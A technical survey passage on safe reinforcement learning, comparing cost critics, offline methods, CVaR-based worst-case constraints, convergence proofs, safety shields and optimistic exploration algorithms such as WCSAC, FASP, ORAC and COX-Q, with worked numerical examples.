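The experiments compared MICE with baselines on four navigation tasks and four velocity tasks, with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six runs per method. The paper reports significantly fewer violations than the baselines and similar or better returns, but shows these results only as curves. On the velocity tasks, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost estimates were much higher than those of ordinary critics and close to the measured costs. It also kept to the limit better than a PID Lagrangian method that used the higher of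 two cost estimates.

Another experiment replaced the artificial cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises every estimate equally, so it gives the policy no information about which actions to avoid. MICE seems to help because it raises the right estimates.

But the memory contains only states where the agent has already incurred a cost, so it does not protect against a hazard the agent has never met. Gao and colleagues also say the memory helps prevent forgetting, but that benefit may be limited because the samples come from the previous version of the policy, which may already have been avoiding the hazard. They suggest building the memory from existing records in areas such as driving, where collecting new examples of unsafe states is too expensive.

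### Learning from recorded data only

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns entirely from a fixed dataset and takes no actions until training is over. It therefore cannot collect new data to correct cost estimates that are too low, and training can lead the policy to choose actions that look good only because the dataset has no examples of them.

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ, 2022), by Xu, Zhan and Zhu, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Guo, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025) that CPQ assigns high costs to both unsafe and unfamiliar actions, and that its reward critic learns only from actions with acceptable predicted costs. They consider the method highly conservative and say this often reduces reward.

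As one safeguard, DRCORL trains a diffusion model (a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise) to imitate the recorded behaviour, and penalises the policy for straying from it. As another, it subtracts a multiple of the average cost estimate for the policy's actions from the cost critic's loss, so training pushes those estimates up. Unlike Conservative Safety Critics, it doesn't push down the estimates for recorded actions.

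The third safeguard is an ensemble estimate of the same form as CAL's, the mean plus k standard deviations. DRCORL compares this estimate with the limit to decide how to update the policy. It updates the policy only to raise reward if the estimate is well below the limit, and only to lower cost if the estimate is well above it. In between, it averages the reward and cost update directions, and if they conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other. A larger k makes the algorithm start reducing cost sooner.

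Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, instead generate examples of what the policy should avoid. Their method, FASP, first gives every recorded step a risk score, which is the largest future cost, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. A collision ten steps away with a cost of 1 gives a score of 0.60. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as unsafe, so steps are marked unsafe from about 13 steps before such a collision.

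FASP then trains a generative network on the recorded states and actions, and uses a classifier to pick out the unsafe examples among its outputs. To produce unfamiliar examples, FASP gives the network cost budgets and risk scores outside the recorded range and keeps the outputs that the network reconstructs badly. The cost critic's average estimate over all these examples must reach a set threshold. A multiplier enforces this, so FASP can push the estimates up less once the average is high enough. FASP also trains the reward critic to assign low values to the same examples.

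Tao and colleagues show that bootstrapping spreads a critic's caution, as well as its errors, to earlier states. When the critic raises its estimate for an unsafe action, its estimates for the states that lead to it also rise. The policy can therefore turn away well before it reaches the hazard, but it may also avoid passing nearby when that would be safe.

Both papers use the DSRL benchmark, a collection of recorded data for safe reinforcement learning. A reward of 0 matches the lowest return in the data and a reward of 1 matches the highest. A cost of 1 equals the limit. The table shows the three tasks that both papers report, with costs in brackets after the rewards.

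| Velocity task | CPQ, run by Guo and colleagues | DRCORL | CPQ, run by Tao and colleagues | FASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) | −1.02 (0.90) | 0.83 (0.00) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71 (14.7) | 0.86 (0.00) | 0.29 (0.71) | 0.98 (0.17) |
| Hopper | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) | 0.39 (15.31) | 0.81 (0.20) |

DRCORL stayed within the limit on all four of its tasks, and FASP on all nine of its tasks. The results for CPQ contradict each other: in one paper it far exceeds the limit on HalfCheetah and is safe on Hopper, and in the other the results are reversed. Differences in settings or training runs could explain this, but the contradiction makes CPQ a poor baseline for judging the newer methods. The two papers' results match only on Ant, where CPQ met the limit but earned far less reward than the worst recorded episode.

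Simpler methods sometimes did better than DRCORL and FASP. On the Walker2d velocity task, Guo and colleagues found that BCQ-Lag, which combines an older offline method with a Lagrange multiplier, had a reward of 0.80 and a cost of 0.07, while DRCORL had a reward of 0.74 and a cost of 0.30. But BCQ-Lag's cost was at least eight times the limit on the other three tasks. In Tao and colleagues' tests, FASP had the highest reward among the safe policies on seven of the nine tasks. On Ant velocity, one of the exceptions, a policy that imitated the safe recorded episodes had a reward of 0.98, compared with 0.83 for FASP.

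Tao and colleagues also varied how early the warning starts. With about 6 steps' warning, the policy met the limit on CarCircle with a reward of 1.00, but broke it on PointGoal2 and Ant velocity. With 14 steps, it was safe on all three tasks, but the CarCircle reward fell to 0.67. With 24 steps, the PointGoal2 reward dropped from 0.86 to 0.31. The best setting depends on the task, and they found it by running the finished policies in a simulator. A designer who has only recorded data would have to choose the setting without that test, or try out policies that might be unsafe.

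## What does "worst case" mean here, and what can be proved?

A policy that meets WCSAC's "worst-case" constraint can still have an episode whose cost is 40 times the limit. In other methods, "worst case" refers to different guarantees, each with its own gaps.

### Four claims with one name

In WCSAC, the worst case is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose α is 0.1, the cost limit is 25, episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1. If one episode in 400 is unsafe at every step and the rest cost nothing, the worst 10% is 40 episodes with an average cost of 1,000 / 40 = 25, so the policy meets the constraint. CVaR approaches the highest possible episode cost only as α approaches 0. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues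 (2023) use "worst case" only for that extreme, where no episode the policy can produce may exceed the limit, however unlikely it is.

For methods such as CAL, the worst case is a large error in the critic. The ensemble's margin is meant to keep the estimate above the true expected cost with high confidence. Even when it does, the limit applies to the mean cost, so single episodes can exceed it. The confidence level is also less reliable once training starts to favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

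Reachability critics predict the highest cost at any single moment instead of a sum. They use a function h(s) that is positive when a state is unsafe. For example, h could be 3 when a robot is 3 cm inside a forbidden zone and −5 when it is 5 cm outside. The ordinary additive equation and the reachability equation (for an environment without randomness) are:

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Q_c(s′, a′)]

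Q_h(s, a) = max(h(s), Q_h(s′, a′)).

If Q_h is exact and at most 0, the robot never enters the zone. With a looser limit of 3, it could stay 3 cm inside for one step or for 500, because the maximum is the same in both cases.

The reachability equation is hard to learn by bootstrapping because a guess that is too high never comes down. If every state has h = −5 but the critic starts at 100, the target is max(−5, 100) = 100. Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor in 2019 to solve this:

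Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), Q_h(s′, a′)).

At γ = 0.99, the guess of 100 now falls to 98.95 after one update and keeps falling. But the discount also weakens distant dangers. If h is −5 until a collision where it is 5, the exact discounted value becomes positive only 68 steps before the collision. Randomness creates another gap if the critic averages over next states. A 1% chance of h = 100 and a 99% chance of h = −5 average to −3.95, which looks safe. (FASP's risk score, the largest discounted future cost, is a close relative of these critics.)

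Robust constrained reinforcement learning considers the worst environment in a set. With U for the set of possible transition probabilities, the constraint is

max over P in U of J_c(π, P) ≤ d.

The set might contain every floor with a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8. The constraint then guarantees nothing on ice, where friction might be 0.1. On the floors it covers, it limits only the mean cost, so individual episodes can still have a high cost.

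### How much robustness does CVaR give?

A limit on CVaR also protects against some errors in the model of the environment. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, starting from what mathematicians call the dual form of CVaR:

CVaR at α = max over ξ of E[ξ × cost], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

ξ is a weight that multiplies each outcome's probability. An imagined adversary chooses the weights to maximize the average cost, making some outcomes more likely and others less likely, but no weight can exceed 1/α. For the ten episodes from earlier, with costs from 0 to 100, the largest weight at α = 0.2 is 5, so the adversary gives 5 to the episodes costing 60 and 100 and 0 to the rest. The average cost is then (5 × 60 + 5 × 100) / 10 = 80, the same CVaR as before.

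Chow and colleagues extended this to the individual steps of an episode. The adversary may rescale the transition probabilities at each step, but the product of the scaling factors along any path must not exceed 1/α. The highest expected cost under this limit equals the CVaR of the episode cost.

For example, a robot makes two independent crossings, each with a 10% chance of a collision that costs 10. The expected cost is 2. At α = 0.1, the adversary could make either collision certain by multiplying its probability by 10. Making both certain would multiply the probability of two collisions by 100, which exceeds the budget of 10. The CVaR is therefore 11, whereas a robust method that gives the adversary a new budget at every step would get 20. Many robust methods allow this because it gives them a simple Bellman equation. Chow and colleagues describe it as very conservative, but note that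 the general robust problem is NP-hard without it, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The protection is limited because the adversary can only multiply probabilities by a bounded factor. An accident with probability zero in training stays at zero, and at α = 0.5, the setting in many of the experiments above, other probabilities can at most double. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if a robot collides in 1% of simulated episodes and 3% of real ones.

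Small errors that occur at every step can also exceed the budget. If each transition on a path becomes 0.5% more likely, a path of 1,000 steps becomes about 147 times as likely, while the budget at α = 0.1 is 10. The policy may still meet the limit in such an environment, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Where the theorem applies, it bounds the mean cost in the changed environment, not the tail. It also requires the true CVaR, so a critic that underestimates CVaR provides less protection than α suggests.

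### Minimising CVaR again at every state

An agent can minimise the expected cost of a whole episode by picking the action with the lowest expected future cost in every state, but the same state-by-state approach doesn't always minimise CVaR.

Suppose half of all episodes end immediately with no cost. In the other half, the robot reaches a junction. Route A costs 10 or 0 with equal probability, and Route B always costs 9. The designer wants a low CVaR at α = 0.4.

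| Route | CVaR measured at the junction | CVaR of the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6.25 |
| B | 9 | 9 |

An agent that calculates CVaR at the junction chooses B, but B is worse over whole episodes. A costs 10 in only 25% of episodes, so the worst 40% includes some that cost nothing, and A's CVaR is 0.25 × 10 / 0.4 = 6.25.

The two calculations disagree because only half of all episodes reach the junction. The worst 40% of those are the worst 20% of all episodes, so the agent at the junction is twice as cautious as the designer intended. A risk level of 0.8 at the junction would correct this, because Route A would then have a CVaR of 6.25 and the agent would choose it.

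This example adds numbers to one from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022). A common strategy in distributional reinforcement learning is to learn a distribution for each action and pick the action with the best CVaR in each state. Lim and Malik proved that this strategy can fail to find the policy with the best CVaR over whole episodes (the static CVaR), even when that policy needs no memory.

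Lim and Malik showed that the strategy can also miss the optimum of nested, or dynamic, CVaR. Nested CVaR treats the CVaR from the next state as a fixed cost, then takes the CVaR again, which is how the two crossings came to 20. Suppose the robot can avoid the whole trip by taking a detour that always costs 9, and Route A is the only route at the junction. The nested CVaR of the trip is 10, so the nested optimum is the detour. The distributional strategy compares 9 for the detour with 6.25 for the trip, so it makes the trip.

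### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Sometimes the best policy for the whole episode does need memory. Suppose a robot arrives at a junction having already incurred a cost of 0 or 20, with equal probability. It can take a steady route that always costs 6, or a gamble that costs 40 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the episode cost is:

- 26 if the robot always takes the steady route
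- 26 if it always gambles
- 24 if it gambles after a cost of 20 and takes the steady route after a cost of 0.

If the robot ignores its past cost, choosing at random doesn't help, because every mixture also gives 26. Only a robot that remembers its past cost can meet a limit of 25. The best policy gambles after the bad start because those episodes are already in the worst half, so only their average cost matters, and the gamble has the lower average.

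The repair is to include the accumulated cost in the state. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

CVaR at α = min over w of (w + E[max(0, cost − w)] / α).

Bäuerle and Ott used this in 2011. For a fixed threshold w, the task is to minimise the average amount by which the episode cost exceeds w. This is an ordinary expected-cost problem if the agent's state includes how much of w remains. After each step, the agent subtracts the cost from what remains and, with discounting, divides by γ. After finding the best policy for this w, the algorithm resets w to the (1 − α)-quantile of that policy's cost and repeats. In the example, w = 20 and the average excess is 2, which gives 20 + 2 / 0.5 = 24.

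The method learns slowly from experience. Lim and Malik point out that the agent may have to repeat the same step many times with different amounts remaining. The learning signal also arrives only at the end of the episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) lists sparse signals as a weakness of newer methods of this kind as well.

Lim and Malik's own algorithm keeps one distribution per state and action and tracks the remaining threshold only to choose actions. If the best policy is unique and needs no memory, then under a further condition on the thresholds its distribution is a fixed point of their update, so training that reaches it stays there. They leave open whether training reaches it from other starting points, though it did on simple problems with known solutions. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023)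 adds that the algorithm takes its threshold from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution can also lead to the wrong policy.

Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to safe reinforcement learning, including a version of SAC. Their agent's state includes the exact accumulated cost, and the agent receives no penalty until that cost exceeds the limit. The penalty is then λ times the total so far, plus λ times each further cost. With λ = 2 and a limit of 25, an episode with a total cost of 25 receives no penalty, and one with a total cost of 26 receives a penalty of 52. They prove that an infinite λ guarantees that no episode exceeds the limit, and that a large enough finite λ keeps the expected cost within it.

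In another version, the penalty covers only the excess over the limit d, which corresponds to capping the average excess at some value β. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint, but by the formula above with w = d, it ensures only that CVaR is at most d + β/α, rather than d. For d = 25, β = 1 and α = 0.1, that bound is 35.

### The repair that failed

Chow and colleagues had proposed adding a different quantity to the state, the current risk level α. In the junction example, the right level was 0.8, not 0.4. Their algorithm adjusts α after each step according to how much of the bad tail lies in each possible next state. Because α lies between 0 and 1, it is easier to handle than an unbounded cost. Many later papers adopted the method.

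Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it can give the wrong answer. In their counterexample, with rewards converted to costs and α = 0.5, an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the agent can accept a guaranteed cost of 100 or take a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. In the second, the cost is always 90.

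Accepting the cost of 100 gives a CVaR of 100. The gamble gives (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90) / 0.5 = 114. The best possible CVaR is therefore 100, but the algorithm calculates 96. With a limit of 98, it would wrongly report that a safe policy exists.

The error happens because the algorithm lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has chosen the weights. In reality the agent commits to a policy first, and CVaR then applies the worst weights to that policy, so the algorithm gives the agent an advantage it doesn't have. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help.

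Hau and colleagues confirm that the method correctly evaluates a fixed policy, which they suggest is why the mistake went unnoticed. Their result doesn't affect methods that add the accumulated cost. They also prove that a similar use of risk levels does work for optimising a quantile.

### What WCSAC checks

In WCSAC, Yang and colleagues keep α the same at every step and do not use the accumulated cost. They train the actor to lower the predicted CVaR of discounted future cost in states sampled from the replay buffer. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes this kind of actor update as similar to the strategy Lim and Malik criticised. If the rewards were equal, WCSAC would choose Route B at the junction for any λ above 0, which would raise the CVaR of the episode from 6.25 to 9.

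Meeting the limit in every state doesn't guarantee that the policy meets it over all episodes. Leave discounting aside, and suppose half of all layouts always cost 25, while the other half cost 250 in one episode out of 100 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is exactly 25 in each kind of layout. Over all episodes, the worst tenth consists of 0.5% that cost 250 and 9.5% that cost 25, so the CVaR is about 36. (WCSAC's multiplier enforces even less, since it only compares the limit with an average over states.)

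Discounting can cause the opposite error. Suppose a policy takes 25 unsafe steps in a row once every 1,000 steps, and the state doesn't show when they will come. Every 1,000-step episode then costs exactly 25, so it meets an episode limit of 25 at every α. But the discounted cost from a given state is high just before the unsafe steps and almost zero long before them. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 15, six times the discounted limit of 2.5, so WCSAC would treat this policy as badly unsafe.

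The replay buffer adds another mismatch, because many of its states come from older policies. Yang and colleagues argue that this matters less as training continues, and that their substitution works well in practice. Their results give some support to this. With α = 0.5 and a quantile critic, the measured CVaR of undiscounted episode cost was 22.6 on PointGoal1 and 20.1 on CarButton1, against a limit of 25. So WCSAC can meet a limit on the tail of episode cost, but its constraint doesn't guarantee this.

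### Which convergence results exist?

Proving that an algorithm converges doesn't show that it converges to the right answer. Chow and colleagues proved that each update of their algorithm brings any two guesses closer together, so it settles on a single solution. Hau and colleagues' counterexample shows that this solution can be wrong.

Enwerem and colleagues (2025) also prove that their update brings guesses closer together, but one of their assumptions is doubtful. They assume that the risk measure never differs between two cost distributions by more than the average gap between their quantiles, which isn't true of CVaR. For example, a cost that is always 0 and a cost that is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0 have an average gap of 1, but their CVaRs at α = 0.1 differ by 10. After multiplying by γ = 0.99, the difference is still 9.9, so an update could push two guesses further apart.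 The assumption would hold if they used the largest gap instead of the average, so it may be possible to repair the proof.

They also claim that training converges in finite time if the losses are convex, the agent explores enough and the learning rate decreases on a suitable schedule. The quantile loss is convex in the critic's predictions, but not in the weights of the multilayer network they trained. Even with convex losses, the result wouldn't carry over directly to WCSAC, because their algorithm chooses from a fixed list of actions and has no separate actor.

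*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for constrained problems with spectral risk measures and proves that it converges to an optimal policy in the tabular setting, where the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action. Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of the quantiles in which worse outcomes get at least as much weight as better ones. CVaR is the case where the weight is 0 up to the (1 − α)-quantile and 1/α beyond it. The algorithm's outer problem searches over auxiliary variables that play the same role as the threshold w, and its inner problem finds the best policy for given values of those variables.

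Deep networks break that condition. Correcting a network's prediction for one state also changes its predictions for others, which doesn't happen in a table. For example, suppose a critic has a single weight, v, and predicts v for one state and 2v for the next. All costs are zero, so the correct value of v is 0. If v starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so training raises v. The target then rises too, and v grows without limit if training uses only this transition. Training on the second state as well could pull v back down, but an off-policy method's replay buffer isn't guaranteed to contain the two states in the right proportions.

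Proofs for tabular methods also usually require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, which is impossible with continuous states and undesirable when some actions cause accidents. Keswani and colleagues' δ/√α bound limits how far an error of δ in the learned distribution can shift CVaR, but it doesn't show that training makes δ small.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence proof for WCSAC. They also say they can't ensure safety during training, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can hardly avoid breaking the limit while it explores.

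## Can these critics keep the agent safe while it is still learning?

Most of the results so far are test costs, which measure the finished policy. Training cost is what the agent incurs while collecting data, and it matters when the agent learns on a real robot or road. The two are nearly the same for an on-policy method. An off-policy method can collect data with a different, more exploratory policy, and the multiplier doesn't constrain that policy's cost.

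A safety critic learns what is dangerous from records of dangerous events, so some agent has to cause those events. But an agent that is too cautious avoids harmless places and never collects the data that would correct its critic. Filtering methods try to stop the agent from taking dangerous actions, while optimistic exploration deliberately sends it towards actions the critic is unsure about.

### Rejecting actions that look risky

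*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020) introduced SQRL, an early filter. Its safety critic predicts the discounted probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a fall. The prediction is 1 in a failed state and γ times the expected prediction at the next step elsewhere. Before each move, the agent draws several actions from its policy, discards those whose predicted risk is above a threshold ε, and picks from the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

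The critic gets its data on dangerous actions in a separate pre-training phase, in a setting where failures can be tolerated, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot. There, the agent favours actions just below the threshold, where the critic has most to learn about the boundary. The agent then learns a harder task with the filter on and the critic fixed.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the critic needs examples of unsafe behaviour, but if it learns from a clumsy early policy, it will rate even careful actions as dangerous, because clumsy actions followed them in the data. They therefore train the critic on episodes in which the filter restricted the agent's actions, so that careful actions are followed by more careful ones.

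A simulated four-legged robot first learned to run at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. During the second phase, it fell in about 5% of episodes with SQRL and about three times as often with plain SAC, which had the same pre-training. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, SQRL's failure rate was 1%. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, it dropped the cube least often with SQRL but did the task better with SAC.

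Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the method tries in the second phase stays under the risk threshold. They assume that the critic is exact and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. They also assume that every safe state has a safe action, and that the probability of any single step into failure is either zero or above ε. They say they make these assumptions only for the analysis, not for the experiments.

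Without the pre-training, the filter couldn't tell safe actions from unsafe ones. An untrained critic might predict a risk near 0 for every action, so all of them would pass. Or it might predict around 0.5 for every action, so all of them would fail and the agent would take the one with the lowest prediction, which would be determined by random noise.

Even a trained filter is subject to the selection effect that makes cost estimates too low. Suppose ten candidate actions each have a true risk of 0.15, the threshold is 0.1, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each action has a 16% chance of passing, so at least one of the ten passes 82% of the time. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that an unsafe action passes.

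Recovery RL (2021) also acts on predicted risk, but when the risk is too high, a second policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety. Methods of this type need an extra controller and rules for switching to it, as Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*.

### Two shields from 2026

A filter that corrects actions just before the agent takes them is often called a shield. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents whose network weights stay fixed after training. Such an agent adapts to a new task by taking the record of its own earlier episodes as input.

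The shield takes the highest cost prediction from an ensemble and compares it with the episode's remaining cost budget. By default, it multiplies an action's weight by e^(−x), where x is the amount by which the prediction exceeds the remaining budget, so over-budget actions become less likely but are still possible. Suppose the budget has 10 left and three equally weighted candidate actions have highest predictions of 9, 11 and 14. Their new weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.02, so the agent picks them with probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. More than a quarter of the time, it takes an action whose highest predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. Kwon and colleagues prefer this to a hard cut-off because a hard cut-off is sensitive to small errors in the critics.

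They compared the same kind of agent with and without the shield on five tasks that differed from the training tasks. On the Ant velocity task, the shield raised the average return from 248 to 324 and reduced the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34. On HalfCheetah, it reduced the cost by 81% but also reduced the return by 39%. They suggest that the shield was too cautious on HalfCheetah because the model it uses to represent the task made its largest prediction errors there. On two navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs than the unshielded one for the first episode or two.

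The shield operates at deployment, but its critics learn during pre-training, as in SQRL, so the accidents they learn from happen before it is switched on. Kwon and colleagues prove that the margin between budget and prediction shrinks from one step to the next by no more than the critics' error plus the model's error. They state that this bound does not certify the safety of the running system.

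Ju and colleagues keep their shield on during training as well. They train a simulated four-legged robot with PPO, and their critic predicts whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next 25 time steps (half a second). The critic is an ensemble, and the shield uses the average of its most pessimistic members' predictions. They call this average a CVaR, but it is taken over the worst critics rather than the worst outcomes, so it addresses estimation uncertainty.

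If the predicted safety is too low, the shield shifts the action in the direction that improves it fastest. With a for that direction, σ for the ensemble's disagreement and λ_s for a fixed setting, the shift is

a × shortfall / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ_s).

For a given shortfall, the correction is weakest where the critics disagree most. With a one-dimensional action, a = 1, λ_s = 1 and a shortfall of 0.5, the correction shifts the action by 0.5 if the critics agree, 0.25 if σ is 1 and 0.05 if σ is 3. The pessimistic average partly offsets this, because disagreement lowers the predicted safety and so increases the shortfall. In the example run that Ju and colleagues plot, the corrections came mainly when disagreement was high.

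The algorithm also rewards the policy for proposing actions close to the corrected ones, so the policy gradually relies less on the shield. Falls become rare as the robot improves, so the algorithm stores unsafe records in a separate buffer and draws a fixed share of every batch from it. This helps the critic retain what it learned from earlier failures.

The trained robots completed more episodes under noise and shoves than robots trained with plain PPO or with a shield that looked only one step ahead. Looking 50 steps ahead instead of 25 tended to worsen results, because the critic was harder to train and became too cautious. These tests all used finished policies. During training, the shield is on from the first episode, but it can't prevent the early falls because the critic doesn't yet have any falls to learn from.

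### Acting on optimistic estimates

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze experiment to show how caution can leave an agent stuck. The agent can reach the goal by a short route or a long one. The short route costs 2 in 85% of episodes and 20 in the other 15%, when a guard that the agent can't observe is present. The long route always costs 4. The short route's mean cost of 4.7 meets a limit of 5, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20.

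SAC-Lag took the short route in all ten training runs, as expected of a method that limits only the mean cost. WCSAC should have learned the long route, but did so in only six of ten runs, and in three of ten when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes. In the failed runs, the agent took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the critic overestimating the cost of the long route, which the agent then explored too little to correct the estimate.

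Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), uses two policies. WCSAC's updates train the cautious one, which the designer will eventually deploy. The other only collects data, and it relies on optimistic estimates:

- for reward, the mean of two critics plus β_R standard deviations
- for cost, the CVaR of a lowered distribution, in which each quantile is the ensemble's mean for that quantile minus β_C standard deviations.

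Suppose two critics estimate the tail cost of an unfamiliar action as 3 and 7, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. With k = 0.5, CAL would add half the standard deviation to the mean and get 6. With β_C = 1, ORAC subtracts the full standard deviation and gets 3. If the limit is 5, the action looks worth trying under ORAC but not under CAL. Trying it produces records that correct the critics whether the true cost is 3 or 40, but if it is 40, the agent has already incurred that cost.

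At each step, ORAC finds the direction in which a small change to the action would most increase

optimistic reward − w × optimistic tail cost,

and shifts the centre of the cautious policy's action distribution that way. A limit on the KL divergence between the two policies fixes the size of the shift, and it shrinks to zero over the course of training. The weight w is λ minus the gap between the cost limit and the optimistic tail cost, or 0 if that is negative. An action that appears well inside the limit is therefore judged mostly on reward.

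In the maze, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in eight of ten with the 10% guard. The maze had a small bonus along the long route, which helped every method a little. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, the gains were much smaller. The table gives the average reward over ten runs, with the CVaR at the stated α in brackets.

| Task | α | WCSAC | ORAC |
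|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.5 | 33.8 (8.7) | 34.2 (8.9) |
| PointGoal1 | 0.25 | 32.1 (10.6) | 32.8 (10.0) |
| PointButton1 | 0.5 | 14.2 (11.9) | 13.9 (9.6) |
| PointButton1 | 0.25 | 10.1 (11.4) | 11.2 (12.7) |

On PointButton1 at α = 0.5, ORAC met the limit and WCSAC did not, but the tail costs varied by about 3 between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. This comparison also used an improved version of WCSAC that calculates CVaR by the method from *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*. In a separate comparison with five runs, the original quantile version had tail costs of 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1, both well over the limit of 10.

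In a third test, the agent had to keep a building comfortable through random power cuts while drawing little electricity from the grid. Both methods kept the tail cost within the limit, and ORAC had the better reward, −1,299 against −1,418. SAC-Lag had a higher reward than either, −606, but exceeded the limit.

More optimism about cost did not always raise the final policy's cost. On PointButton1, the tail cost was 14.3 with β_C = 0.5, 9.6 with β_C = 1 and 10.3 with β_C = 1.5. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that above some level, optimism helps the agent collect more useful data about uncertain actions. Two of these settings had only four runs, so the evidence is tentative.

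These figures all describe the cautious policy. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at deployment. Its weight w discourages high-cost actions, but no constraint limits the cost incurred during data collection.

### When reward and cost pull in different directions

Li and colleagues designed constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning (COX-Q) to add that missing limit. It also shifts the policy's actions to collect data, but it chooses the direction and length of each shift separately.

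When the predicted mean cost is within the limit, the direction is the one that raises the optimistic reward estimate fastest, although the published pseudocode keeps a cost term here as well. When it exceeds the limit, the starting point is the reward direction minus λ times the cost direction, as in ORAC. But a strong reward gradient can outweigh the cost gradient and take the agent further into danger.

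Suppose a car can accelerate or steer away from traffic. One unit of acceleration adds 3 to the predicted reward and 1 to the predicted cost. One unit of steering reduces the predicted cost by 1 and doesn't change the reward. At λ = 0.5, the combined direction is 2.5 units of acceleration for every 0.5 units of steering, which raises the predicted cost by 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

COX-Q requires that the shift should not lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted cost. If the combined direction fails either test, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest direction that passes both. Here that is 1.5 units of each. The cost stays level, and the reward still rises. (The real calculation also takes account of how much the policy varies each part of the action, which this example treats as equal.)

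### How far to go

After choosing a direction, COX-Q calculates how far the agent can move before the predicted mean cost reaches the limit. Suppose the discounted limit is 2.5, the current prediction is 2.1, and each unit of movement adds 0.2. Li and colleagues set the maximum shift to 6 units, which would raise the prediction to 3.3, so COX-Q stops at 2 units, where the prediction reaches 2.5. If the prediction is already over the limit and the direction would raise it further, COX-Q sets the length to zero. The agent then follows its ordinary policy, which may itself exceed the limit.

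This calculation depends entirely on the critics. If they estimate the cost at 2.1 when it is really 4, the agent moves the full 2 units. COX-Q therefore has a second control based on the average measured cost of recent steps. It gradually reduces the maximum length when that average is over the limit and raises it when the average is under. Like the multiplier that Keswani and colleagues adjust using observed costs, this control reacts only after the costs have occurred. It can also remove only the extra exploration, so the cost of the underlying policy remains.

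Li and colleagues say that the method assumes accurate cost estimates. When the critics are unreliable, especially early in training, the method does not effectively control the safety cost the agent incurs while collecting data.

### Dropping the lowest cost quantiles

To make the estimates more reliable, COX-Q adapts truncated quantile critics, a 2020 method that reduces overestimation of reward by pooling the quantiles from several critics, sorting them and dropping the highest. COX-Q instead drops the lowest quantiles when estimating cost.

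For example, if one critic predicts cost quantiles of 0, 2 and 10 and another predicts 1, 4 and 13, the six values have a mean of 5. Dropping the lowest two leaves 2, 4, 10 and 13, with a mean of 7.25. Pooling also makes the training target steadier, because each critic's error has less influence on it.

Unlike CAL's margin, the truncation enters the training target, so a little truncation at every backup can add up to a large overestimate. This may help if it cancels an underestimate of similar size. But dropping low values can't make up for accidents missing from the data. If every critic predicts zero at every quantile, the mean is still zero after the truncation.

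Pooling has another drawback, which Li and colleagues name as their main limitation. Because all the critics learn from the same pooled target, their estimates may become similar even for unfamiliar actions, and COX-Q's exploration depends on differences between those estimates.

COX-Q was first tested on four velocity tasks, with ten runs per method. Its test cost soon fell almost to zero and its training cost levelled off near the limit, while each of the other off-policy methods exceeded the limit on at least one task. These results are reported as curves, and the limit itself is unclear because the main text gives 5 per episode and the appendix gives 25.

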